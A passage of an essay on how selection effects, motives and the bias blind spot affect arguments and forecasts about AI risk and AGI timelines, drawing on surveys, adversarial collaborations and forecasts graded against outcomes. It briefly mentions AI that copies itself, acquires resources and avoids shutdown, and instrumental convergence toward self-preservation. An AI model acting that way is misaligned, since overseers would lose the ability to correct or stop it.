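In 2023 Nuño Sempere applied Trammell's model to AI. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community has put as much effort into finding counterarguments.

He quotes members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, who compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so a fair-minded reader who compares what the two sides have written may think the defenders are winning. The discussion also included the counterexample of evolution's supporters, who once compiled similar collections of rebuttals to creationists and were right. An imbalance in effort therefore doesn't show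 that the side with more advocates is wrong, but it does weaken the claim that this side must be right because its arguments look better.

The Samotsvety members also considered who leaves the field. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the danger below one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years as a dissident. So will a neuroscientist who thinks that larger networks won't be enough, or an engineer who finds progress slow. Their objections when they leave would probably be weak, and AI safety researchers would have good answers, but their case might be much stronger if they spent years working on it.

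Sempere has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer rejects the theory for a different reason and can be convinced individually. The 107 believers would report the same thing. But people could also make different mistakes about a true theory, so the variety of objections doesn't settle whether the theory is true.

Sempere gives the example of a dispute that his own circle seemed to consider settled. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated the danger from AI by splitting it into steps and combining their probabilities. This method tends to produce lower estimates, because even ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all happening. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that the method is biased. Sempere felt social pressure to accept this and move on, but he wanted to give some probability to each view. MIRI's Rob Bensinger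 replied that he found Soares's arguments good but that it would be too strong to say they had "debunked" the other view.

Despite his doubts, Sempere gave about a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He rejected more confident forecasts, such as a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes. He did so partly because of selection, but he also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts and the social pressure in his community.

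He worried that if he discounted what AI safety researchers say because only believers develop such arguments, he might be unable to learn from them even when they are right. He said several things could still change his mind, including checking which ways of thinking predict progress in AI, trying the latest models himself, and listening to people he trusts for independent reasons. He told Bensinger that proofs and very compelling arguments would move him too, but vague ones much less. He also expected the imbalance to affect his own essay, because he had spent a few days on it and a whole community could easily spend weeks arguing against it.

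### Bensinger's reply: look up the other side

Bensinger replied that we would also expect to see many arguments for AI risk if the risk were real, because people notice good arguments and repeat them. To treat the arguments as suspect, a critic needs evidence about the people or process that produced them. Without that evidence, the critic can object whatever mix of arguments believers give. If they give many more reasons for doom than for hope, the critic can say they are hiding the hopeful ones, and if they give equal numbers, that they can't really think doom is likely.

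Bensinger had published a long list of reasons to worry less. Another commenter thought this one post counted for little against everything MIRI had written about the dangers. Sempere answered that the large number of medieval proofs of God can be explained without a conspiracy, and that the problem may lie with the group rather than with any of its members.

Sempere and Bensinger disagree less on this point than they seem to. If the same arguments would exist whether or not AI is dangerous, the number of them has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives Sempere no evidence that the danger is exaggerated and Bensinger none that it is real.

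Bensinger also proposed a remedy, which was to spend a few more minutes searching for the other side's best arguments. He argued that some selection affects every widespread claim, but that people have debated AI risk for decades, so this extra search is usually enough. Even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He suspected that more effort had gone into arguments against AI risk, but that it was shallower, the kind people make to win an office debate or write a newspaper column.

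His advice is good for a reader who has never looked. But a search finds only what somebody has written, and the Samotsvety members were worried about objections that nobody stayed long enough to develop. Bensinger's remark about shallow effort tends to support their worry. The age of the debate is also less reassuring if the subject has changed. Sempere notes that many early arguments were about imagined systems quite unlike those deep learning has produced, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. Bensinger thinks deep learning makes the danger greater, because people can't easily see or control what happens inside such systems. People have had far less time to develop objections to that newer claim.

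### Arnold's reply: judge how well the critics argue

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, answered Noosphere89 from his own experience. He at first hesitated to fully accept the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. Over four years he read critics' replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, and became more confident because he thought the critics had not understood or addressed the main points. He has since found critics who do engage with most of the real points. None has persuaded him that AI isn't extremely risky, but some have given him other ways to look at the problem that might change what people should do about it.

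As in the game with the sticks, a poor objection can be evidence for the claim it attacks if the critic would have used any better one he knew. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reaches the same conclusion from a statistical model of arguments in *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*. An economist who has debated AI at length probably would have used a better objection if he knew one, but a stranger may just give the first one he thinks of.

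Andy Masley, in *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, warns against learning anything from uninformed critics. He suggests that few people who object to Marxism could patiently explain what is wrong with its theory of value, so Marxists mostly meet people who can't, and conclude that their opponents are ignorant or cruel. Masley made the same mistake at 17, when a conservative acquaintance objected to a treaty on nuclear weapons by asking how America would fight terrorists without them, and he took this as evidence that conservatives were wrong. He now thinks it was no evidence at all, since most people know little about most subjects and will criticise any unusual idea badly. He advises believers to look for critics who know the basic facts and aren't simply defending their own side.

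Noosphere89 shared this essay, *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, on LessWrong, partly as an answer to Arnold. One commenter there argued that an idea becomes more probable if people who ought to be able to find its flaws try and fail, but that failed attempts by people unprepared to criticise it are almost no evidence for it.

A bad objection to a claim should raise a reader's confidence in the claim much more when it comes from a critic who has studied the subject than from a casual one. If 97% of casual critics argue badly when a claim is true and 95% do when it is false, a bad objection from one of them should raise her confidence from 20% to only 20.3%. If critics who have studied the subject for months argue badly 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, a bad objection from one of them should raise it from 20% to about 43%.

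A harder problem with Arnold's test is that he judged the critics' arguments himself. In Trammell's model, all 107 believers think that every departing sceptic has made a poor objection, and they would think so even if the claim were false. To meet Christensen's independence requirement, Arnold would need a way of judging critics that didn't rely on his own view of AI. Another commenter observed that critics may reason sensibly from different premises and still seem to be making elementary errors, and suggested that each side practise describing the other's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. A critic who can do this has probably understood the main points, whatever Arnold thinks of the critic's conclusion.

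### Do arguments still count for anything?

In the first discussion, Noosphere89 agreed with Arnold that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought selection was so strong that arguments could provide only "a very limited amount of evidence". In the later discussion, Noosphere89 said bad criticism was basically no evidence. On this view, people can overcome selection only where events show who was right, or where outsiders can easily check the work, as in mathematics.

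In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander finds that false medical theories can sound very convincing to anyone who isn't an expert in the relevant subfield. The medical establishment protects itself by refusing to trust an idea, however plausible, until repeated studies have tested it.

But Noosphere89's conclusion depends on whether a reader's errors at different steps of an argument are independent. Suppose she accepts a step 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% when it is false. If her errors are independent, accepting all ten steps gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and should raise her probability for the claim from 20% to 45%. If she accepts all ten because she liked the first one, she has in effect made only one judgment, and her probability should rise only to 22%.

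An onlooker learns less from seeing who believes the claim. With the same figures, believers would make up 90% of the people who heard round ten if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, a difference that is hard to detect in a small community. The difference is clearer among everyone who heard the first round. Of every 1,000 of them, 349 would accept all ten rounds if the claim were true, and 107 if it were false. A poll of specialists misses this difference because it leaves out the people who stopped before round ten.

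Noosphere89 mentions that in some fields a few exceptional people do much of the important work, so a small group might understand something that everyone else has missed. From outside, such a group looks much like one misled by the selection of arguments that reached it.

### The same filter among sceptics

Suppose the professor who expects AGI no earlier than 2070 teaches a ten-step case that current methods can't produce general intelligence. Students who doubt the second step take jobs at AI companies, and those who doubt the fifth move to another department. After thirty years, most of the people who know his whole case accept it. He can dismiss each former student by pointing out that most people who heard the disputed step found it convincing. He also hears many poor arguments for early AGI, often from people who were just impressed by a chatbot, and these may make him surer than he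 should be. Noosphere89 accepts that refuting bad arguments for doom can mislead optimists about AI, though less than refuting bad arguments for hope misleads pessimists.

Bensinger's account of incentives suggests that the sceptics' filter could be larger, because machine-learning researchers far outnumber those who study catastrophic risk. In *Can arguments change minds?* (2023), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues more generally that an argument's effect depends on how messages spread through networks of attention as well as on its content and quality. Good arguments about early AGI may never reach the people they would challenge, whether sceptics in the professor's department or people in the laboratory who expect AGI soon.

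Some arguments for early or dangerous AI may not reach anyone. A researcher who thinks she has found an easy way to build a dangerous system has a good reason not to publish it, and companies have reasons to withhold results. But a reader could defend any date by appealing to secret arguments, so he needs some sign that they exist before giving them weight. One such sign would be a company spending money in a way that only makes sense if it expects AGI soon.

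### Paying people to hear the whole case

A survey of experts can easily show a pattern that selective exposure to arguments would also produce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of AI safety. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

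*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the economic consequences of such risks, takes the survey to show that experts disagree partly because some have encountered more safety arguments than others. Learning the arguments may make experts worry, or experts who found the introductory arguments silly may have stopped reading before they reached instrumental convergence. Asking experts only once what they know and what they believe can't show which came first.

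In a better test, experimenters would choose people at random from a suitable group, such as machine-learning researchers, and pay them to study the best cases for and against a forecast from beginning to end. Random selection would keep sympathetic volunteers from skewing the sample, and payment would discourage less sympathetic people from leaving. The experimenters could record each person's opinion after every round. If objections were spread evenly over the ten steps, the result would fit Trammell's model. If most people rejected the same step, that step would probably be weak. Funding able sceptics for several years would also show whether their objections improve with work.

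Open Philanthropy paid for a partial version of this, giving the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on its questions. They also forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) links to some of the individual reviews and gives each forecaster's probabilities, so readers can look for the steps that reviewers doubted most.

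These reviewers had a reason to keep reading even if the first few pages didn't convince them. But superforecasters are not a random group, and they earned the title on questions that usually resolve much sooner. The commission centred on a report arguing that the danger is serious, and there was no opposing report of similar depth. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, so the side that already had a developed case also paid for the review.

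Other projects have made people listen to opponents they might otherwise have ignored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a contest that rewarded participants for arguments that persuaded others. But neither format provides the years of work that the Samotsvety members thought an undeveloped objection might need. A course on AI safety, or the professor's department, could start cheaply by asking everyone who leaves which step of the argument they rejected, then paying a few of them to write the best case they can for their objection.

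## What happened when claims of bias were tested?

If money or fear distorts people's reports, those with the motive should make different mistakes from those without it. Researchers can measure the difference when many people report on similar questions and the answers eventually become known. They have done so for decades in medicine and finance. There is much less evidence about AI forecasts, but a few accusations of bias against forecasters can now be compared with data.

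### Drug trials and stock recommendations

Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products, and most published trial reports name the funder. Researchers can therefore group trials by funding source and count how often the results in each group favour the treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers often treat this comparison as a medical study in which industry money is the intervention.

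In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 such comparisons. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Cochrane's 2017 update, which drew on 75 comparisons and more than 8,000 trials, had similar results.

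An effect of this size is a reason to discount the trials, but not to ignore them. Suppose that sponsors' drugs are as good as the others tested, and that their money only ever turns unfavourable reports into favourable ones. A ratio of 1.32 then means that about 24% of the favourable industry reports are favourable because of the sponsor, and the other 76% would have been favourable anyway. The 2012 review also found no difference between the two groups in the usual measures of how well researchers had run the trials. One possible explanation for the gap was that some authors drew conclusions their data didn't justify, which a reader can catch by looking at the data.

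Trials seem more likely to favour the sponsor when industry is the only funder than when it shares the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, which makes the first group about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor. The study reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which looks far larger than Cochrane's 1.32 because odds ratios exaggerate differences in percentages when nearly every result is favourable.

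Some fields show no clear effect. Of 11 studies in surgery, five found a significant link between funding and results and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of bacteria and fibres added to infant formula. But only 11 of those trials declared non-industry funding. Industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions about 1.26 times as often (32 of 40, compared with seven of 11). The review therefore can't distinguish no effect from an effect almost as large as Cochrane's.

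Investment analysts have a similar conflict of interest when their own bank has sold a company's shares to the public. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations from these analysts with those from analysts at other firms. The shares recommended by the conflicted analysts did worse, and investors had not fully allowed for the bias. *Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) followed recommendations from 1996 to 2003. Independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat those of investment banks by almost 8 percentage points a year, but the banks did better when the advice was to hold or sell. A bank that hopes for a company's business has little reason to criticise its shares, so the banks' better record on hold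 and sell advice fits the earlier point that a statement against interest deserves at least the usual weight.

These results apply only partly to AI. A drug company nearly always gains when its drug looks good, whereas the laboratory head could gain from an early date or a late one. Medicine has thousands of similar trials, some without a commercial sponsor, while most informed forecasts of AGI come from people with some stake in the subject. Investors can judge an analyst's recommendation within a year or so, but nobody can yet score a forecast for 2028. A trial produces data that limit what its sponsor can claim, while the laboratory head relies more on her own judgment. Her motives could therefore have a larger effect than a drug company's, or a smaller one if she expects people to remember her date.

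### Do people predict AGI for the end of their own lives?

The Maes–Garreau law is more precise than most accusations of bias because it implies a particular date for each forecaster. Under the law, people who hope that technology will save them from death will expect it to arrive just before they would otherwise die.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. According to a second-hand account, she collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

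In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and if the predictor gave a date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that.

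In 55 cases he and Kaj Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. Chance alone could produce a figure like this, since about 17% would fall in that ten-year window if the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths.

AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law in a different way, using a later version of the same dataset. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in about 10. Age and the predicted wait would therefore have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero. AI Impacts concludes that the law is either very weak for human-level AI or masked by something else.

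The Maes-Garreau law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save people from death much more directly than human-level AI would. These tests also don't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking. Hope might lead a 30-year-old to expect AI in 15 years, but a test of the law wouldn't detect this because the date is well before her likely death. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. This would be a better test of the suspicion that Amodei expects cures soon because he hopes for them.

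### A mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Researchers supposedly choose such a date because it lets them claim to be working on something important, and they will probably retire before anyone can prove it wrong. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence for the joke.

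Thirteen of the 33 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as non-expert fell in the same range, so expert and non-expert predictions looked alike. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else about when AI would arrive. If that were right, critics would have good reason to discount every expert's timeline, whatever the expert's motives.

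But AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later explained that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. The public dataset recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not whether they were an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

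Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation instead.

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and four times as likely as people outside all three groups. They may have been biased by a need for their field to matter. But the gap could also exist because people who already expected such dates were more likely to enter the field, or because AGI researchers knew more. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, and a table of opinions can't show which group was right.

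### Who answers a survey?

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them. Surveys reduce this self-selection by asking everyone in a defined group, but they cannot remove it, because most people don't reply. AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026, used answers from about 8% of the addresses contacted. Its 2022 survey had a response rate of 17%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but the effect can then be large. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 30% of researchers expect AGI soon, and that 12% of that group answer the survey, compared with 6% of other researchers. The overall response rate would be about 8%, and those who expect AGI soon would provide 46% of the answers. A survey team can compare respondents with non-respondents on public information such as seniority, country and publications.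 It can also check whether people who needed several reminders answered differently from those who replied at once. If these checks find no difference, a large distortion becomes less likely, but they cannot show what the non-respondents believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics can reasonably suspect that this difference contributed to the experts' higher estimates of the danger. But worry about AI can also lead people to effective altruism, and the percentages don't show which came first.

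How a survey asks a question can matter even more than who answers it. The institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Respondents' motives don't explain a gap that large, so a critic comparing two surveys should compare their questions before looking for bias.

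### Two months of argument about AI risk

After the tournament, the institute examined why thoughtful people disagree so much about the danger from AI. In April and May 2023, it paired people worried about AI with sceptics and asked them to find out what divided them. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of this project.

Each side had 11 members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried side were all experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population or economy at a tiny fraction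 of its present size for at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

The sceptics' arguments explain at most part of the small movement on the worried side. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

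The project weakened several common explanations of the disagreement. The sceptics hardly changed their minds after studying the case for the danger for a median of 80 hours, and they could summarise the other side's arguments well, so it is less likely that they dismiss the danger because they haven't studied the case for it. The worried participants could also summarise the sceptics' arguments, which counts against the idea that they had only listened to each other.

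Another explanation is that the two sides expect AI to improve at different speeds over the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

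The sceptics also thought that AI could do serious harm. They gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, it would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% on the worried side. Many of them found their own estimates for 2100 worryingly high. A critic would therefore be wrong to say that these sceptics cannot imagine a bad outcome.

The two sides still differed in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Either outlook could come from experience, temperament or a person's social circle, and the institute left open how much non-rational influences contributed. It found that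 both sides expected to change their minds if their peers did. The institute thought the more likely reason was that they would treat their peers' opinions as evidence, rather than that they wanted to fit in, but it had not yet distinguished between these explanations.

The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so the size of the initial gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. This selection could also explain the lack of movement if people with extreme estimates are unusually stubborn. But when researchers choose people for their extreme answers and ask them again, the gap usually shrinks, because some of those answers were partly accidental. Here, the sceptics' estimate was still less than a hundredth of the other side's.

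Scholars in other fields also often keep their beliefs after adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Someone who attributes the AI result to emotion or group loyalty needs to explain why similar results are so common in other fields.

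### Forecasts that events have settled

A better way to test for bias is to compare forecasts with what happened. Near the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people to forecast what would happen in AI in 2025. The 421 people who took part were recruited mainly through social media and the site's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad. Critics would expect a group like this to exaggerate.

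*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote it with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the analysts were not outsiders. But the questions had fixed numerical answers, which left the analysts little room to flatter the participants.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
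|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
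| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on one of the five benchmarks, clearly underestimated it on two, and were nearly right on the other two. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. A general tendency to exaggerate AI would explain the error about public concern but not the one about revenue. Perhaps people who worry about AI overestimate how soon others will worry too, in which case their bias affects their view of the public more than their view of the technology.

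The forecasters' clearest error on a benchmark came partly from a bias argument. Many of them thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because those scores would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The motive was plausible, but the forecasters expected a best score of 62% and the actual best was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the same reasoning also contributed to a second error, in which they expected OpenAI to classify a model as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons later than it did. A larger cause of that error was their doubt that AI could give non-experts real help with such weapons.

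Epoch AI also compared participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a year of results gave no good reason to single out either group as biased.

People less immersed in AI have often expected too little of it. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's 2026 panel may also have underestimated AI on software tasks. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI reached the range that the panel typically forecast for the end of the year.

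### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) erred in the other direction. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and surpass humans by the end of 2027. Because it included many numbers, Kokotajlo and colleagues could later estimate how fast events were moving compared with the story.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

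The newest grading, from August 2026, is more favourable. Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the change may come from the method, because the group dropped some older predictions, including its benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The group also listed some clear failures. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened, and AI companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. The largest error was in public attention to AI, as the group had chosen to measure it.

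The authors were grading themselves, and they have an interest in doing well. That interest matters less for revenue or benchmark scores, which anyone can look up, than for how much AI speeds up programmers, which they had to estimate from evidence with opposing biases. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI made them work about four times as fast by April 2026, but employees of an AI company probably overestimate its products. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but people who thought AI useful were less willing to join the study, since taking part meant doing some work without it. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

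He also argued that the staff's bias hardly affects the trend. Their estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and if they had always exaggerated the gain by the same proportion, its growth rate would be correct even though every estimate was too high. This reasoning usefully limits what a bias argument can explain, but it is weaker here because the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users and the second was an average from a different survey.

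The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that, in building its forecasting model, its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen those of a simplified version before setting some of his inputs. Three methods had given nearly the same date for AI that could replace a company's programmers, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same group had chosen the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had chosen them.

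### What do errors in opposite directions show?

The superforecasters expected less AI progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* described more. People who accuse the superforecasters of assuming that life will go on as before would predict the first error, and people who attribute *AI 2027* to hype or fear would predict the second. These matches alone don't show that either accusation was right.

But this pattern would be common even if nobody were biased. If each group is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the truth will fall between their forecasts half the time. Whenever it does, the group that predicted faster progress will have been too fast and the other too slow, which matches the accusations. The pattern is evidence of bias only if it keeps recurring on separate questions.

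Independent questions about AI are hard to find, because one surprise can affect many of them. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. Someone who had not foreseen this kind of model would have forecast too low on both, and a critic might mistakenly count the two errors as independent evidence of bias.

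Some errors also have ordinary causes. The 2025 survey gave its participants an outdated revenue figure. With the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast about $19 billion, which is closer to the result but still far too low. The *AI 2027* graph of how quickly the length of AI's coding tasks would grow contained a plotting error. By early 2026, AI had advanced at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. A critic who saw only the graph might have wrongly blamed the gap on fear or ambition.

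Whether a forecast was too early also depends on what it was meant to predict. *AI 2027* is set in 2027 because its forecasters thought that was the single most likely year, although their central estimates were later. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance of happening in 2027, and a smaller chance in each of many later years, considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks the event probably won't happen then. Slower progress than in the scenario is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasters' estimates were too early.

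The gold medal was about 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast of 8.6% as under the superforecasters' 2.3%. This likelihood ratio is some reason to trust the experts more on similar questions, but a single miss doesn't show why the superforecasters gave the lower figure. They may have assumed that the world changes slowly, known less about the latest models, or reasoned well from the evidence available in 2022.

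It is also weak evidence about the danger from AI, because a sceptic who was badly wrong about mathematics could still be right about extinction. The debaters themselves estimated that learning the answers to the best questions that events will settle by 2030 would leave about 95% of their disagreement in place.

Revisions to a forecast can also be used to test for bias. A forecaster who has used all her evidence should not be able to predict whether her next revision will be earlier or later, because if she expected to move her date later, she should move it now. If forecasters' dates keep moving later, as Valentine expected, that would suggest they started with a bias towards early dates.

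The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions in August and November also moved the group's dates earlier. In November, according to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Three moves in the same direction are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that the group had moved its dates too far into the future in 2025.

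Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure. He asks why they didn't believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace until they heard it from METR's researchers. They may have discounted the companies' statements because the companies profit from excitement. If METR is right, some of them discounted too much, as the forecasters did with Cybench.

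## Why is bias easier to see in other people?

A forecaster who discounts an AI company's statements too heavily may be judging the company more harshly than she judges herself. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they showed each bias and how strongly the average American did. On average, they rated themselves lower on all eight.

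Stanford students might have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, but it remained overall. Twenty years later, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reported a gap for every bias studied, in two larger samples of Canadians and Americans.

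| Study | What people rated | Scale | Themselves | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, 24 students | Eight biases | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 (average American) |
| Pronin and colleagues, 30 students | The same eight biases | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 (average classmate) |
| Pronin and colleagues, the same 30 students | Procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy | 1–9 | 5.68 | 5.05 (average classmate) |
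| Mandel and colleagues, 653 adults | Seven of 14 biases | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 (average respondent) |
| Mandel and colleagues, 404 adults | Six biases | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.84 (average respondent) |

The students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own work will take). People usually find out that they have these failings, for example when they miss a deadline. In another survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, and equally prone to those that are easy to notice. But most of the hard-to-notice biases were also more embarrassing, so vanity may explain part of the difference. These results suggest that the laboratory head might readily admit that her projects run late while denying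 that her need for investors affects the dates she forecasts.

### Thoughts for oneself, behaviour for others

One explanation is that people use different evidence to judge their own bias than to judge other people's. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, asked participants to judge either their own bias or other people's, and to report how they had decided. Participants relied more on looking for thoughts and motives when they judged themselves, and more on how people generally behave when they judged others.

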